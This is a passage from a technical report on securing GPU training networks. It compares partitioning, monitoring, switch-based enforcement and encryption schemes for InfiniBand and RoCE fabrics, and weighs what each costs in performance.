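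Oracle says it also gives every device its own management key, changes the keys daily, and locks the SMP firewall before handing over a server. Its staff receive alerts when switches drop packets with the wrong partition key. This is one of the most detailed public accounts of a secured InfiniBand fabric, but it is Oracle's own description rather than an outside test.

### Virtual networks and access lists on RoCE

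RoCE operators can divide their networks with ordinary Ethernet tools. A VLAN (virtual local area network) is a group of switch ports that can exchange traffic only with each other. VXLAN does something similar across a larger network by wrapping each packet in another one that carries a virtual network number. An access list is a set of rules in a switch about which addresses and ports may communicate.

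Access lists are less precise for RDMA than for most traffic. All RoCE traffic shares one destination port, so an ordinary rule can block RDMA between two machines but cannot allow one connection and block another. A remote administrator might also get past the rule by using a permitted machine's address, unless the switch accepts each address only from a particular cable.

In Oracle's RoCE clusters, a server has no access to the fabric until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting machines to a network. Oracle's control system then configures the switch port for the customer's cluster. The authentication system runs on a separate network. InfiniBand has no equivalent step, which is one reason Oracle had to redesign its security when it added InfiniBand.

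| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partitions, VLANs and VXLANs | Ordinary traffic between groups of machines | Attacks from inside a group |
| Management keys | Configuration changes by someone without the key | Anyone who has copied the key or controls the manager |
| SMP firewall | Fake subnet management packets from a customer's server | Ordinary RDMA attacks |
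| 802.1X | Unknown machines joining the fabric | Anything an admitted machine does afterwards |
| Access lists | Traffic between particular addresses | Forged RDMA packets between permitted addresses |

### If an attacker controls the manager or a switch

An attacker who controls the subnet manager can defeat the partitions completely. They could add their own node to a victim's partition, or route the victim's traffic through a switch they control. The keys don't prevent this, because the manager issues them. According to NVIDIA's documentation for software that assigns partitions to customers, the software's guarantees depend on "a properly hardened UFM and subnet manager".

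An attacker who compromises a switch is in the path of its traffic and can turn off partition checks on its ports. The receiving card still checks the partition key, but the attacker can copy a valid key from passing packets. According to NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager*, the subnet manager can run inside a switch on fabrics of up to 2,048 nodes, so a single break-in could give an attacker control of both. RoCE fabrics don't have a subnet manager, but the system that configures their switches has similar power.

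Flaws disclosed in 2026 make such a break-in more plausible. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists three high-severity flaws in NVIDIA's switch software:

- CVE-2026-24184 could let an attacker run code on switches with Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. The flaw is in how the software processes LLDP messages, which neighboring devices use to exchange information about their links.
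- CVE-2026-24183 could let an attacker gain extra privileges on the same software.
- CVE-2026-24185 could do the same in NVOS, which runs on NVIDIA's InfiniBand and NVLink switches. The cause is a configuration error in how the software handles remote logins.

The LLDP flaw is the most worrying for a training fabric. Each node is cabled to a switch, so an administrator of a node might be able to send the switch a malicious LLDP message and become an in-path attacker. The advisory doesn't give the conditions for an attack, so this is an inference from how LLDP works. NVIDIA released fixes on August 18, and the advisory reports no attacks.

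In July, NVIDIA also released fixes for its ConnectX and BlueField network cards, which enforce partitions and check memory keys. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the affected versions but doesn't describe the flaws, so it is unclear whether any of the flaws would let an attacker bypass these checks. The same advisory covers DCGM Exporter, a program that collects GPU measurements, which shows that monitoring tools can also add weaknesses.

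### What tests of GPU clouds found

The best independent evidence about isolation between customers comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the firm's tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. ("Neoclouds" are companies that mainly rent out GPUs.) The testers used ordinary customer access and standard diagnostic tools, and described two failures on InfiniBand fabrics.

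In one case, the provider had created a private partition but left the default one active. A routine query returned the names of 532 machines and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider.

In the other, the provider had made the testers' nodes full members of both their private partition and the default one, and had not set any management keys. The testers could see 80 nodes on the fabric, but a basic connection test between their own four nodes failed. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its usual checks.

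Seeing another customer's machines is much less serious than reading their memory, and the testers didn't try to read memory over InfiniBand. But these errors removed a barrier that should have kept a remote administrator's packets away from other customers.

The tests don't show how common such errors are. The article has "most" in its title but doesn't give the number of providers that failed the InfiniBand checks. At least one of SemiAnalysis's findings about visible endpoints dates from November 2025, so some examples may not come from the 2026 tests. The marketing team of the provider involved twice asked the firm to remove or rephrase that finding, saying that engineers had since fixed the keys. Customers who rely on providers' public statements may therefore hear less about such failures than about isolation features.

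The results may not apply to the largest AI companies either. Nanos and colleagues report that these companies generally rent bare servers, insist on stricter security, and give the provider's staff read-only access to their systems.

Some providers do more. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), an earlier review, describes how CoreWeave gives each customer a separate partition key. For customers with the strictest security requirements, CoreWeave doesn't allow SHARP on a fabric they share with others.

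CoreWeave also has a BlueField card in every node. Because the card runs its own operating system, the provider can enforce rules there without trusting the customer's server. But in the card's default mode, the server's administrator, who is the customer on a rented bare server, can reach the card's internal computer and replace its software. In early checks of a handful of providers in 2026, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server with this access open.

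A change to the card remains after the server is wiped, so it could affect the next customer. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks the server's access to the card. NVIDIA's standard design uses BlueField-3 mainly for the frontend and storage networks, so this mistake threatens those networks more directly than the training fabric.

### Separating jobs inside one organization

A company with a whole cluster to itself still has reasons to divide it. Nanos and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even a customer who rents an entire data center hires interns and consultants and works with outside partners. They also described how AI companies run low-priority experiments on spare nodes and interrupt them when the main training run needs the machines. An experiment that uses a poorly checked software package may therefore run on the same fabric as the company's most valuable model.

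Products and cloud services mostly draw the boundary around the customer. In 2026, NVIDIA introduced three ready-made security profiles for InfiniBand:

| Profile | Intended use | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| General | One organization | Basic, out of the box |
| Bare Metal Cloud | Several customers | Separate partitions |
| Secured Bare Metal Cloud | Several customers with high security needs | Separate partitions, the full set of management keys, and limits on management traffic |

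A company that chose the profile meant for a single organization would get the least protection. It could choose a stricter one, but it would still have to decide how to divide its own users.

Oracle assigns a partition to each compute cluster, so two jobs in the same cluster share one. A customer could presumably create a separate cluster for sensitive work, but then couldn't move nodes as freely between projects.

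Isolation can also fail within a node. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, groups containers into units called pods. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) explains that NVIDIA offers two ways to give pods access to InfiniBand. One shares the network card among all pods that request it. The other uses SR-IOV, a standard that makes one card appear as several virtual cards. The paper proposes a way to control which users of a Kubernetes cluster can use RDMA on Slingshot, a network for supercomputers. This suggests that separating RDMA users within one cluster was still a research problem in 2025, at least on some networks.

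On the public evidence, weak segmentation is more plausible for jobs inside one organization than for customers of a large cloud. This evidence doesn't prove that companies leave their internal fabrics undivided, because they may use private tools or not publish what they do.

### Why the traffic is hard to inspect

Since RDMA bypasses the firewalls and logging tools on the nodes, an operator who wants to inspect the traffic has to copy it at the switches. A 400 Gb/s port running at full speed receives 50 GB of data a second, or about 4.3 million GB a day, and an 800 Gb/s port receives twice as much. The 64-node job in the earlier example has 512 ports. If each averaged 100 Gb/s, the operator would have to store more than 500 million GB a day. Copying all the traffic from every port would also require about as much spare switch capacity as the job itself uses.

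Even a full copy of the traffic might not reveal much. A security tool for web traffic can search for known malicious files or commands, but a gradient is a long list of numbers, and an altered list looks much like a genuine one.

Flow records, which the LLMPrism tool described earlier uses to tell jobs apart, require fewer resources. An operator could also use them to look for intruders, because a transfer between two unrelated jobs would be suspicious. This would not detect an in-path attacker, who doesn't need to create a new flow.

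### What operators measure

Operators have many tools for finding slow or broken parts of a training job. NVIDIA's *Networking Reliability and Observability at Scale with NCCL 2.24* gives an example from RAS, NCCL's built-in monitoring system. In a job with 32 ranks, 26 had started collective operation number 6,650, while the other six had reached only 6,649. A brief gap like this is normal, but if the numbers stop rising, an engineer knows which ranks to examine. RAS is on by default and also reports ranks that have crashed.

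NCCL Inspector, an optional plugin, logs each collective's type, size, duration and speed. NVIDIA's *Fusing Communication and Compute with New Device API and Copy Engine Collectives* recommends leaving it on all the time. Google's similar tool, CoMMA, is used to find stragglers, the slow ranks that make the others wait. Google Cloud made it generally available in July 2025. Switches and network cards also count packets and errors.

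Some attacks would show up in these measurements, but often in a form that looks like an ordinary fault.

| Measurement | What it might reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| RAS reports | A crash caused by forged packets | Who caused the crash |
| NCCL Inspector and CoMMA | A slowdown caused by deliberate congestion | Copied data, or altered data of the normal size |
| Traffic and error counters | A flood of packets or a sudden rise in errors | A few forged packets among billions |
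| Alerts for wrong partition or management keys | Attempts to cross a partition or reconfigure a device | Attacks that use valid keys |

In the tampered all-reduce described earlier, a switch changed a running total from 3 to 7. The message kept the same size, took the same route and could arrive at almost the same time. The performance measurements would all look normal, even though every rank would end up with the wrong average. An attacker who only copied the data would leave even less evidence.

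The alerts in the last row come closest to intrusion detection. They depend on segmentation, because an intruder has no boundary to violate if every machine is in one partition.

The measurements can also help an attacker. In their 2026 tests, Nanos and colleagues found that one provider's monitoring dashboard used an access key that could read every customer's measurements, including project names, GPU use and NVLink traffic. One of those customers was a national intelligence agency. Earlier work on traffic patterns suggests that an outsider could learn a lot about a training job from such data.

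### Enforcing and logging RDMA in the switch

Xing and colleagues built Bedrock to show that switches could do some of the security work that RDMA takes away from the operating system. Bedrock runs on programmable Ethernet switches, which can read the RDMA fields in each packet and apply custom rules at full speed.

To stop one machine from posing as another, the switch checks that each packet's network address belongs to the cable it arrived on. Stopping a local user is harder because their packets come from the same machine as the victim's. In the earlier example, the victim's queue pair 100 sends to queue pair 500 on another node, and the attacker's queue pair 101 tries to send there too. Bedrock makes each packet carry its sender's number in place of the destination's:

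1. A small program in the operating system records which process created each queue pair.
2. When a program sets up a connection, Bedrock replaces the destination number with the sender's own number. The victim's packets now carry 100 and the attacker's carry 101.
3. The switch has a table of approved connections. It changes 100 to 500, but it has no entry that turns 101 into 500, so the attacker's packets don't reach the victim's connection.

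The switch can also restrict which memory addresses a connection may read or write. It logs requests rather than all the data and packs eight log entries into each packet. A separate server collected these logs using less than one processor core.

Bedrock blocked all the impersonation attacks in the tests, and its logs helped detect a Pythia-style side-channel attack. On a standard set of storage workloads, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04.

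These results suggest that enforcement and logging don't have to ruin performance. But the tests used 25 Gb/s network cards and one switch with 100 Gb/s ports, not a large fabric running collectives. Bedrock used 69% of a scarce type of switch memory when the switch held as many access rules as it could. Changing the destination number invalidates a checksum inside the packet, so the researchers turned that checksum off and relied on Ethernet's.

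Bedrock relies on the switches being secure, so it offers no protection if an attacker controls one. An administrator of a rented server could probably disable the program in the operating system, but the switch would still check which machine the packets came from.

### Why operators leave the fabric open

Speed is the usual explanation for not inspecting or partitioning traffic on the training fabric. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that makers of hardware for one-sided communication usually put performance and low cost ahead of security. Speed is a good reason not to inspect every packet, but it is a weak argument against partitions, because the network cards and switches check partition keys in hardware.

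A better reason is that a job's private partition would have to change every time the job started, grew or replaced a failed node. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that experienced providers keep 2% to 6% of their nodes spare for such replacements. Partition changes can be automated, as Oracle does when customers add or remove servers. But an organization may start many jobs a day, and an error in any of these changes could stop a job.

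Faults are also hard to diagnose. Nanos and colleagues note that a hardware failure may first appear as a stuck collective, which doesn't show what caused it. Users of AWS's network told them about having to search through four or five layers of software and hardware. Restarting a job can take 10 to 15 minutes, and on 10,000 GPUs a 15-minute restart wastes 2,500 GPU-hours. A wrong partition setting is another possible cause, as the SemiAnalysis testers found when they couldn't connect their own nodes.

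Strict firewall rules can also interfere with recovery. Huang and colleagues describe how ByteDance's RDMA system falls back to TCP when an RDMA connection fails. If a firewall blocked the TCP connection, the operator might discover this only during a failure.

Habit also matters. InfiniBand became established in scientific computing, where many people share a machine but the environment is, in Oracle's words, "not adversarial in nature". When Oracle's engineers started securing InfiniBand for cloud customers, they found few practical guides and had to rely on the specifications and their own tests. NVIDIA wrote in 2026 that its isolation features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. The company was promoting a simpler way to turn them on, but it was also admitting a shortcoming in how its own product is used.

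Users sometimes resist tighter controls too. Some of CoreWeave's customers complained that its security settings prevented them from using common tools for measuring performance.

Finally, many operators rely on the outer perimeter, which doesn't help once an attacker has a stolen login or a malicious package inside it.

Together, these reasons justify not recording all the traffic, and perhaps not creating a partition for every short experiment. But they don't justify giving machines full membership in the default partition or leaving management keys unset, because limited membership and management keys add almost no overhead once the operator has set them up correctly. Separating the main training run from experiments would also require far fewer changes than separating every job.

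### What NIST and RAND ask for

*High-Performance Computing Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, divides a large computing system into four zones: one for user logins, one for management, one for storage, and one for the computing nodes and their fast network. It recommends protecting each zone according to its role, but notes that security measures can reduce performance.

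A cluster with separate management, storage and user networks already follows much of this plan. But the training fabric is entirely within the computing zone, so an operator could separate the four zones and still let every training node reach every other one. NIST's zones therefore support the perimeter approach more than they count against it, although they would help against an attacker on a login server who targets a control port.

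RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends more protection because it focuses on securing the model rather than the computing system. It defines five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. Its recommendations include keeping weights on a few systems with controlled access and monitoring, and using confidential computing to protect the weights while in use.

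RAND's recommendation fits fully sharded training poorly, because the job spreads the weights over every node and sends them across the fabric at each step. To follow it, an operator would have to treat the entire fabric as one of the protected systems. Monitoring only performance would not be enough, because it would not reveal someone copying the weights.

RAND also recommends physically limiting how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. This would not slow training and would help even if the fabric stayed open. A slower connection would lengthen the transfer times calculated earlier, giving the operator more time to notice a theft. The limit would not stop someone from changing the model while it trains.

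## What encryption and authentication cost

Dividing and monitoring a fabric leaves its traffic readable. Encrypting and authenticating the traffic would stop many of the attacks described so far, and the usual reason for not doing so is that it slows training. Even small slowdowns matter in large jobs. A run that occupies 10,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 7.2 million GPU-hours, so each 1% of slowdown adds 72,000 GPU-hours.

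Published measurements range from almost no slowdown to one job running more than 40 times slower. The slowdown depends mostly on which hardware does the encrypting, and the worst results come from an emulation.

### Where the keys are

In the four-rank example, rank 1 sends a partial sum of 3 through a switch to rank 2 on another node.

MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links, encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. Rank 1's network card encrypts the packet. The switch decrypts it, encrypts it again with another key and sends it on. Someone tapping a cable can't read the packet's contents, but a compromised switch has the 3 unencrypted and can change it to 30.

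IPsec can encrypt traffic from one network card to the other, so the switch never has the key. But everyone on the two nodes normally shares one key, which is why IPsec did not stop the local attacker in NeVerMore.

PSP, which Google developed for its own data centers, also works between network cards but can give each connection its own key. The receiving card doesn't have to store these keys, because it can recompute each one from a master secret and an identifier in the packet. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a proposal from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, would bring a similar method to IPsec. One use it lists is large computing jobs in which many machines communicate.

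The remaining schemes are sRDMA, a research design with a key for each queue pair; the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, a new networking standard; and NVLink encryption, part of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

| Scheme | Who shares a key | Local user | Remote administrator | In-path attacker | Control-port attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two ends of one cable | Not stopped | Not stopped if their machine is on the fabric | Stopped at a cable, but not at a switch | Not stopped |
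| IPsec | Two machines | Not stopped | Stopped, on RoCE | Stopped, on RoCE | Stopped if the policy also covers the job's TCP ports |
| PSP | Two machines or one connection | Stopped if each connection has its own key | Stopped | Stopped | Same as IPsec |
| sRDMA | One connection | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Ultra Ethernet | A group of endpoints | Stopped only if outside the group | Stopped only if outside the group | Stopped | Not stopped |
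| NVLink encryption | GPUs in one node or rack | Stopped from reading NVLink | Not stopped on the fabric | Not stopped on the fabric | Not stopped |

"Stopped" here means the attacker can't read or alter the protected data. An in-path attacker can still drop packets, and a malicious software package inside the job can use the job's keys.

### sRDMA's key for each connection

Taranov and three colleagues at ETH Zurich published sRDMA in 2020. The application gives both ends of a connection the same secret key and chooses a level of protection. The sender's network card adds a small security header to each packet, and the receiver's card checks it before writing to memory.

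The lowest level authenticates only the packet's headers. This would stop another machine from injecting packets, but an in-path attacker could leave the headers alone and change the data, for example from 3 to 30. The middle level authenticates the whole packet, and the highest also encrypts the data. At every level the routing information stays readable, so ordinary switches can still deliver the packets.

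Taranov compared the space that sRDMA and IPsec need on a card with N connections:

| Scheme | Added to each packet | Memory for keys | Memory for counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 32 bytes | 16 × N bytes | 16 × N bytes |
| sRDMA | 16 bytes | 16 × N bytes | 10 × N bytes |
| sRDMA with a shared base key | 16 bytes | 16 bytes | 10 × N bytes |

IPsec adds 0.8% to the size of a 4,096-byte packet, and sRDMA adds 0.4%. They would add 50% and 25%, respectively, to a 64-byte message, but most training data travels in large packets.

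In the last row, the card stores one base key for a whole protection domain and computes each connection's key from it, using the addresses and queue pair numbers at both ends. With 10,000 connections, this takes about 100,000 bytes in total, compared with 320,000 for IPsec. But anyone who steals the base key can compute all the others.

The prototype ran on a Broadcom network card with eight general-purpose processor cores and circuits that speed up encryption. According to the abstract on the website of Taranov's co-author, the prototype reached the link's full speed and added less than 9% to latency. This is good evidence that protecting RDMA doesn't have to make it slow. However, the card had 25 Gb/s ports, and a current card would have to do the same work at 400 or 800 Gb/s.

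### Ultra Ethernet's group keys

Ultra Ethernet is meant to replace RoCE for AI and scientific computing. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) reports that some participants at the first meeting wanted to standardize an existing variant of RoCE. The group instead designed a new transport protocol, which let it include security from the start. Version 1.0 appeared in June 2025, and the latest revision is dated July 16, 2026, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026).

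The specification groups endpoints into "secure domains" and covers how an endpoint joins, leaves and rejoins a domain, how to replace keys, and how to reject replayed packets. heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* explains that members of a domain can share a group key and that they all trust one another. The cipher is AES-GCM, which encrypts data and computes an authentication tag at the same time.

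A group key keeps the number of keys small, but an attacker who takes over one node can pose as any other member. NCCL's TLS mode has the same weakness. A domain covering only one job would limit the damage to that job.

Encryption seems to be optional in Ultra Ethernet, so an operator who buys the equipment can't assume that it is on. The specification's table of contents lists packet formats with and without encryption, and SemiAnalysis says that a job "can" include encrypted domains. However, heise online describes encryption as standard on every connection.

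### What operators could buy in 2026

IPsec is the most established way to secure RoCE traffic. According to Taranov, NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx cards gained support for it in August 2020. Native InfiniBand has no comparable standard product.

MACsec hardware also exists, but using it for RDMA is less common. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) describes running the encryption on OCTEON cards, which have their own processors. Kubernetes, the cluster software, places a job only on nodes whose cards support both RDMA and MACsec. The talk includes a demonstration but no speed measurements. The cards handled RoCE in software, so any measurements would have been a poor guide to speeds in a training cluster.

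Ultra Ethernet security was at an earlier stage. Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* reported that companies were already implementing version 1.0 of the specification when it came out. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* offers a circuit design for speeds of up to 1.6 Tb/s that a chip maker could build into a network card. A design is weaker evidence than a finished card, and neither would show that anyone trains models with the encryption turned on. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* expects RoCE and Ultra Ethernet to coexist for some time.

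NVLink encryption is already available for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's owner cannot read, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. All the GPUs on a server must belong to the same virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection to all 72 GPUs in a rack.

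Companies that train on several kinds of chip can't rely on a single confidential computing scheme. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that Anthropic trains on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing.

### Emulated encryption on four GPUs

The most worrying measurements come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of data-parallel training in which the GPUs encrypt everything they send to each other. On four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long as without protection. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, it took 41.6 times as long.

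Encryption slows ring all-reduce because every rank sends and receives data at each transfer. In the four-rank ring, which has six transfers, this adds six encryptions and six decryptions per rank. During the first three transfers, each rank has to decrypt the data it receives before adding its own values. During the last three, it only passes on finished sums, but it still has to decrypt them and encrypt them again for the next rank.

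In an all-reduce on n GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × (n − 1) of these operations. PyTorch splits the gradient across many all-reduces so that it can start sending before the GPUs have calculated the whole gradient. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, or 142 × 12 = 1,704 operations on each GPU. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed only five all-reduces and 60 operations, and its steps took 3.29 times as long.

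The slowdown seems to depend much more on the number of operations than on the amount of data. Doubling the number of GPUs from four to eight increases the data each rank sends in a ring by only 17%, but the slowdown for GPT-2 XL roughly doubled, to 81.8 times. Lee and colleagues also found that encrypting and checking a 430 MB transfer took only 1.6 times as long as a 44 MB one. When they combined the gradients into fewer, larger transfers, the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

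Training took 1.81 times as long on average with a tree as with the ring, because the GPUs in the middle of the tree did more of the encryption while the others waited.

These figures are a poor guide to real products. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this kind of multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to do the encryption. They checked their emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the training times differed by at most 16%. But they used only one GPU for that test, so they couldn't check whether the emulated traffic between GPUs was realistic. They also trained GPT-2 on only one text at a time per GPU, which left little computation to overlap with the delays.

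The study is better evidence of what happens when encryption adds a large fixed overhead to each message. Adding encryption in software could cause the same problem.

### Measurements on eight Blackwell GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used NVIDIA's real NVLink encryption on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job there twice, once with confidential computing and once without. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but the paper also includes unfavorable results.

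| Study and model | GPUs | Encryption between GPUs | Time per step compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4 | Emulated in software | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | 4 | Emulated in software | 3.03 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, fully sharded | 2 | Emulated in software | 1.21 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | Blackwell hardware | 1.13 times |
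| Asad and Grunseid, same model, FP8 | 8 | Blackwell hardware | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 8 | Blackwell hardware | 1.11 times |

For the 16-bit model, a training step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted collectives. This is plausible because the eight GPUs shared the work on every layer and constantly exchanged results. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of all-reduce from 185 GB/s to 156 GB/s. If encryption slowed collectives by the same proportion in training, however, they would have to take up about 10 of the original 13.95 seconds to explain the extra 1.85 seconds.

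Confidential computing also encrypts the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, which added at least 12 microseconds to each command in the paper's tests and may account for some of the delay. The paper has no direct measurement of how much, because the tools that time each part of a step don't work in this mode.

The paper's explanation for the FP8 result, that encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of a shorter step, is less convincing because the FP8 step wasn't shorter. Without protection, it took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit step. The 24% figure may reflect something specific to this setup.

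NVIDIA advertises much smaller slowdowns for inference. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5% on a server of newer B300 GPUs. Training involves more communication between GPUs, so Asad and Grunseid's results are a better guide to the slowdown in training, at least on a single server.

### Why these results don't settle the cost between nodes

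All of these tests used GPUs within one server. NVLink encryption doesn't cover data sent to another node over InfiniBand or RoCE, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure such transfers.

Confidential computing could slow traffic between nodes much more, because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA on the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested. Data must instead pass through main memory on both servers, and the GPU and CPU encrypt the data they exchange. The researchers measured about 10 GB/s per GPU on this path, while a 400 Gb/s network port can carry 50 GB/s.

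In the earlier 64-node example, about 17 GB of weights enters each port during a forward pass, which takes about a third of a second at the port's full speed. At 10 GB/s it would take 1.7 seconds, and the backward pass and the gradients would be delayed in the same way. Another test in the same paper measured only 3.5 GB/s from CPU to GPU, and at that speed the transfer would take almost five seconds. A job could overlap part of the transfer with computation, so these figures estimate the transfer time, not the slowdown.

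The data would also need separate encryption between servers. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck once a job spans several nodes.

A newer standard called TDISP should eventually let the network card and GPU exchange data directly inside the protected environment. According to Asad and Grunseid, the necessary support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

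An operator can avoid this problem by encrypting data only while it crosses the fabric. With IPsec on the network card, for example, the GPU can pass unencrypted data to the card through GPUDirect RDMA as usual, and the card encrypts it before sending it. This protects the data from someone who controls a switch, but not from someone who controls the server.

Few measurements of this approach exist, and apparently none come from a large training job. The sRDMA prototype was benchmarked between two servers over a link that is slow by current standards. *RoCE BALBOA* added AES encryption to an open 100 Gb/s RoCE card, which shows that the encryption can sit directly in the data path, but it didn't test how much this would slow language model training.

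A rough calculation suggests that the cost could be small if the card can encrypt at the full speed of the link:

- IPsec's 32 extra bytes make each full-size packet 0.8% larger. If communication takes up 20% of a training step and none of it overlaps with computation, the step takes about 0.16% longer.
- If a transfer normally takes 2 microseconds and encryption adds 9%, each transfer takes 0.18 microseconds longer. A ring of 1,024 ranks needs 2,046 transfers in sequence, so each all-reduce takes about 0.4 milliseconds longer.

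A slower card that could encrypt at only half the speed of the link would double the communication time and make the training step take 20% longer.

Encrypting on the CPU instead would be impractical at these speeds. Asad and Grunseid give a limit of 13.9 GB/s for one core, so a node with eight 400 Gb/s ports would need about 29 cores to encrypt its outgoing traffic and another 29 to decrypt its incoming traffic. It would also lose the benefit of GPUDirect RDMA.

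### Keys for thousands of ranks

Encryption and authentication also require creating, delivering and replacing keys. A job with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 nodes. If every pair of nodes had its own key, the job would need about 78 million keys, and each node would need 12,499 of them. If setting up each key took a millisecond of the node's time, this would add about 12 seconds to every start and restart. Nodes that communicate in a ring or tree use far fewer connections, though mixture-of-experts models may need many more than a ring or tree does.

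A single group key would be much easier to deliver, but a node that leaves the job may still have it. An operator who sends a faulty node to another customer or a repair shop, for example, would have to wipe the node reliably or give the other 12,499 nodes a new key.

Changing a key during a job takes coordination. If rank 1 switches to the new key before rank 2 has it, rank 2 will reject rank 1's packets. The nodes must therefore accept both keys for a short time, and the system must prevent anyone from replaying old packets during that time. Ultra Ethernet's specification covers both key rotation and the rejection of packets from an earlier period. NCCL's TLS mode avoids the problem by keeping one key for the whole job.

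The service that distributes the keys also becomes a valuable target. SemiAnalysis describes a trusted service in Ultra Ethernet that creates and ends jobs and manages their endpoints. An attacker who controlled it could probably add their own machine to a job, much as an attacker who controls InfiniBand's subnet manager can add one to a partition. If the service failed, new jobs might be unable to start.

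Encryption and authentication add work for engineers more than they slow training. That work probably explains more of the reluctance to encrypt than the published benchmarks do, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### Diagnosing faults in encrypted traffic

An engineer who captures unencrypted RoCE packets can see the queue pair numbers, sequence numbers and memory addresses, and use them to find out why a transfer failed. IPsec hides all of these. Switches that inspect RDMA fields, as in Bedrock, would also need the keys to keep working.

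Encryption also creates new faults. If two nodes have different keys, each discards the other's packets, which may look like a broken cable. The operator would need a separate count of authentication failures to tell a key mismatch from a cable fault. A rise in that count could also be the first sign of tampering.

Confidential computing restricts diagnosis much further. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. It also disables JTAG, a hardware interface for debugging. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so an engineer could try to reproduce a problem in that mode.

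In Asad and Grunseid's tests, earlier programs sometimes left a GPU in a faulty state in which it appeared fully busy but ran slowly. One early test showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true figure was 2%. They had to reboot the system between runs to get reliable results, which would take a lot of machine time on a cluster with thousands of nodes.

### Switches that add up gradients

End-to-end encryption conflicts with SHARP because the switches have to read the gradients to add them. With a cipher like AES-GCM, adding encrypted values gives a meaningless result, and no rank would have produced a valid authentication tag for the total.

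An operator can turn SHARP off and let the ranks do the adding, but in a large ring each rank then sends nearly twice as much data. Turning SHARP off could therefore slow a job that depends on it far more than the encryption itself would.

Another solution is to give the switches the keys. Honda (2025) presented SDP, an encrypted protocol for data centers that lets network devices change messages if they share the key. SDP isn't an RDMA protocol, but the same idea could apply to SHARP. MACsec is already compatible, in principle, with switches that sum data, because each switch decrypts every packet anyway.

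Both methods would protect against someone tapping a cable, but not against a compromised switch. CoreWeave's rule against SHARP on shared fabrics for its most security-conscious customers suggests that at least one provider thinks it is worth giving up the extra speed for some jobs.

Confidential computing causes a similar loss inside the server. It blocks a feature of NVIDIA's NVLink switches that sends one message to several GPUs at once, so programs that depend on that feature have to use another method. Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks include this effect for the software they tested.

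### Where speed is still a good reason

Speed is a poor reason to leave start-up and coordination messages over TCP unprotected, because the messages are small and the GPUs spend most of their time on other work. Setting up many encrypted connections could slow start-up on 100,000 GPUs, but an operator could measure the delay before rejecting encryption.

On RoCE, encryption probably reduces performance only slightly if the network card can encrypt at full speed. An operator with such cards who still refuses to encrypt needs another reason, such as key management or the loss of SHARP. Without a test on a large cluster, though, it is too early to promise that IPsec reduces performance by less than 1%.

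Operators of native InfiniBand networks can't turn on a slower but safer mode for RDMA traffic, because NVIDIA doesn't offer a standard one. They would have to move to another kind of network or wait for new hardware, and either would be a much larger burden than any encryption overhead.

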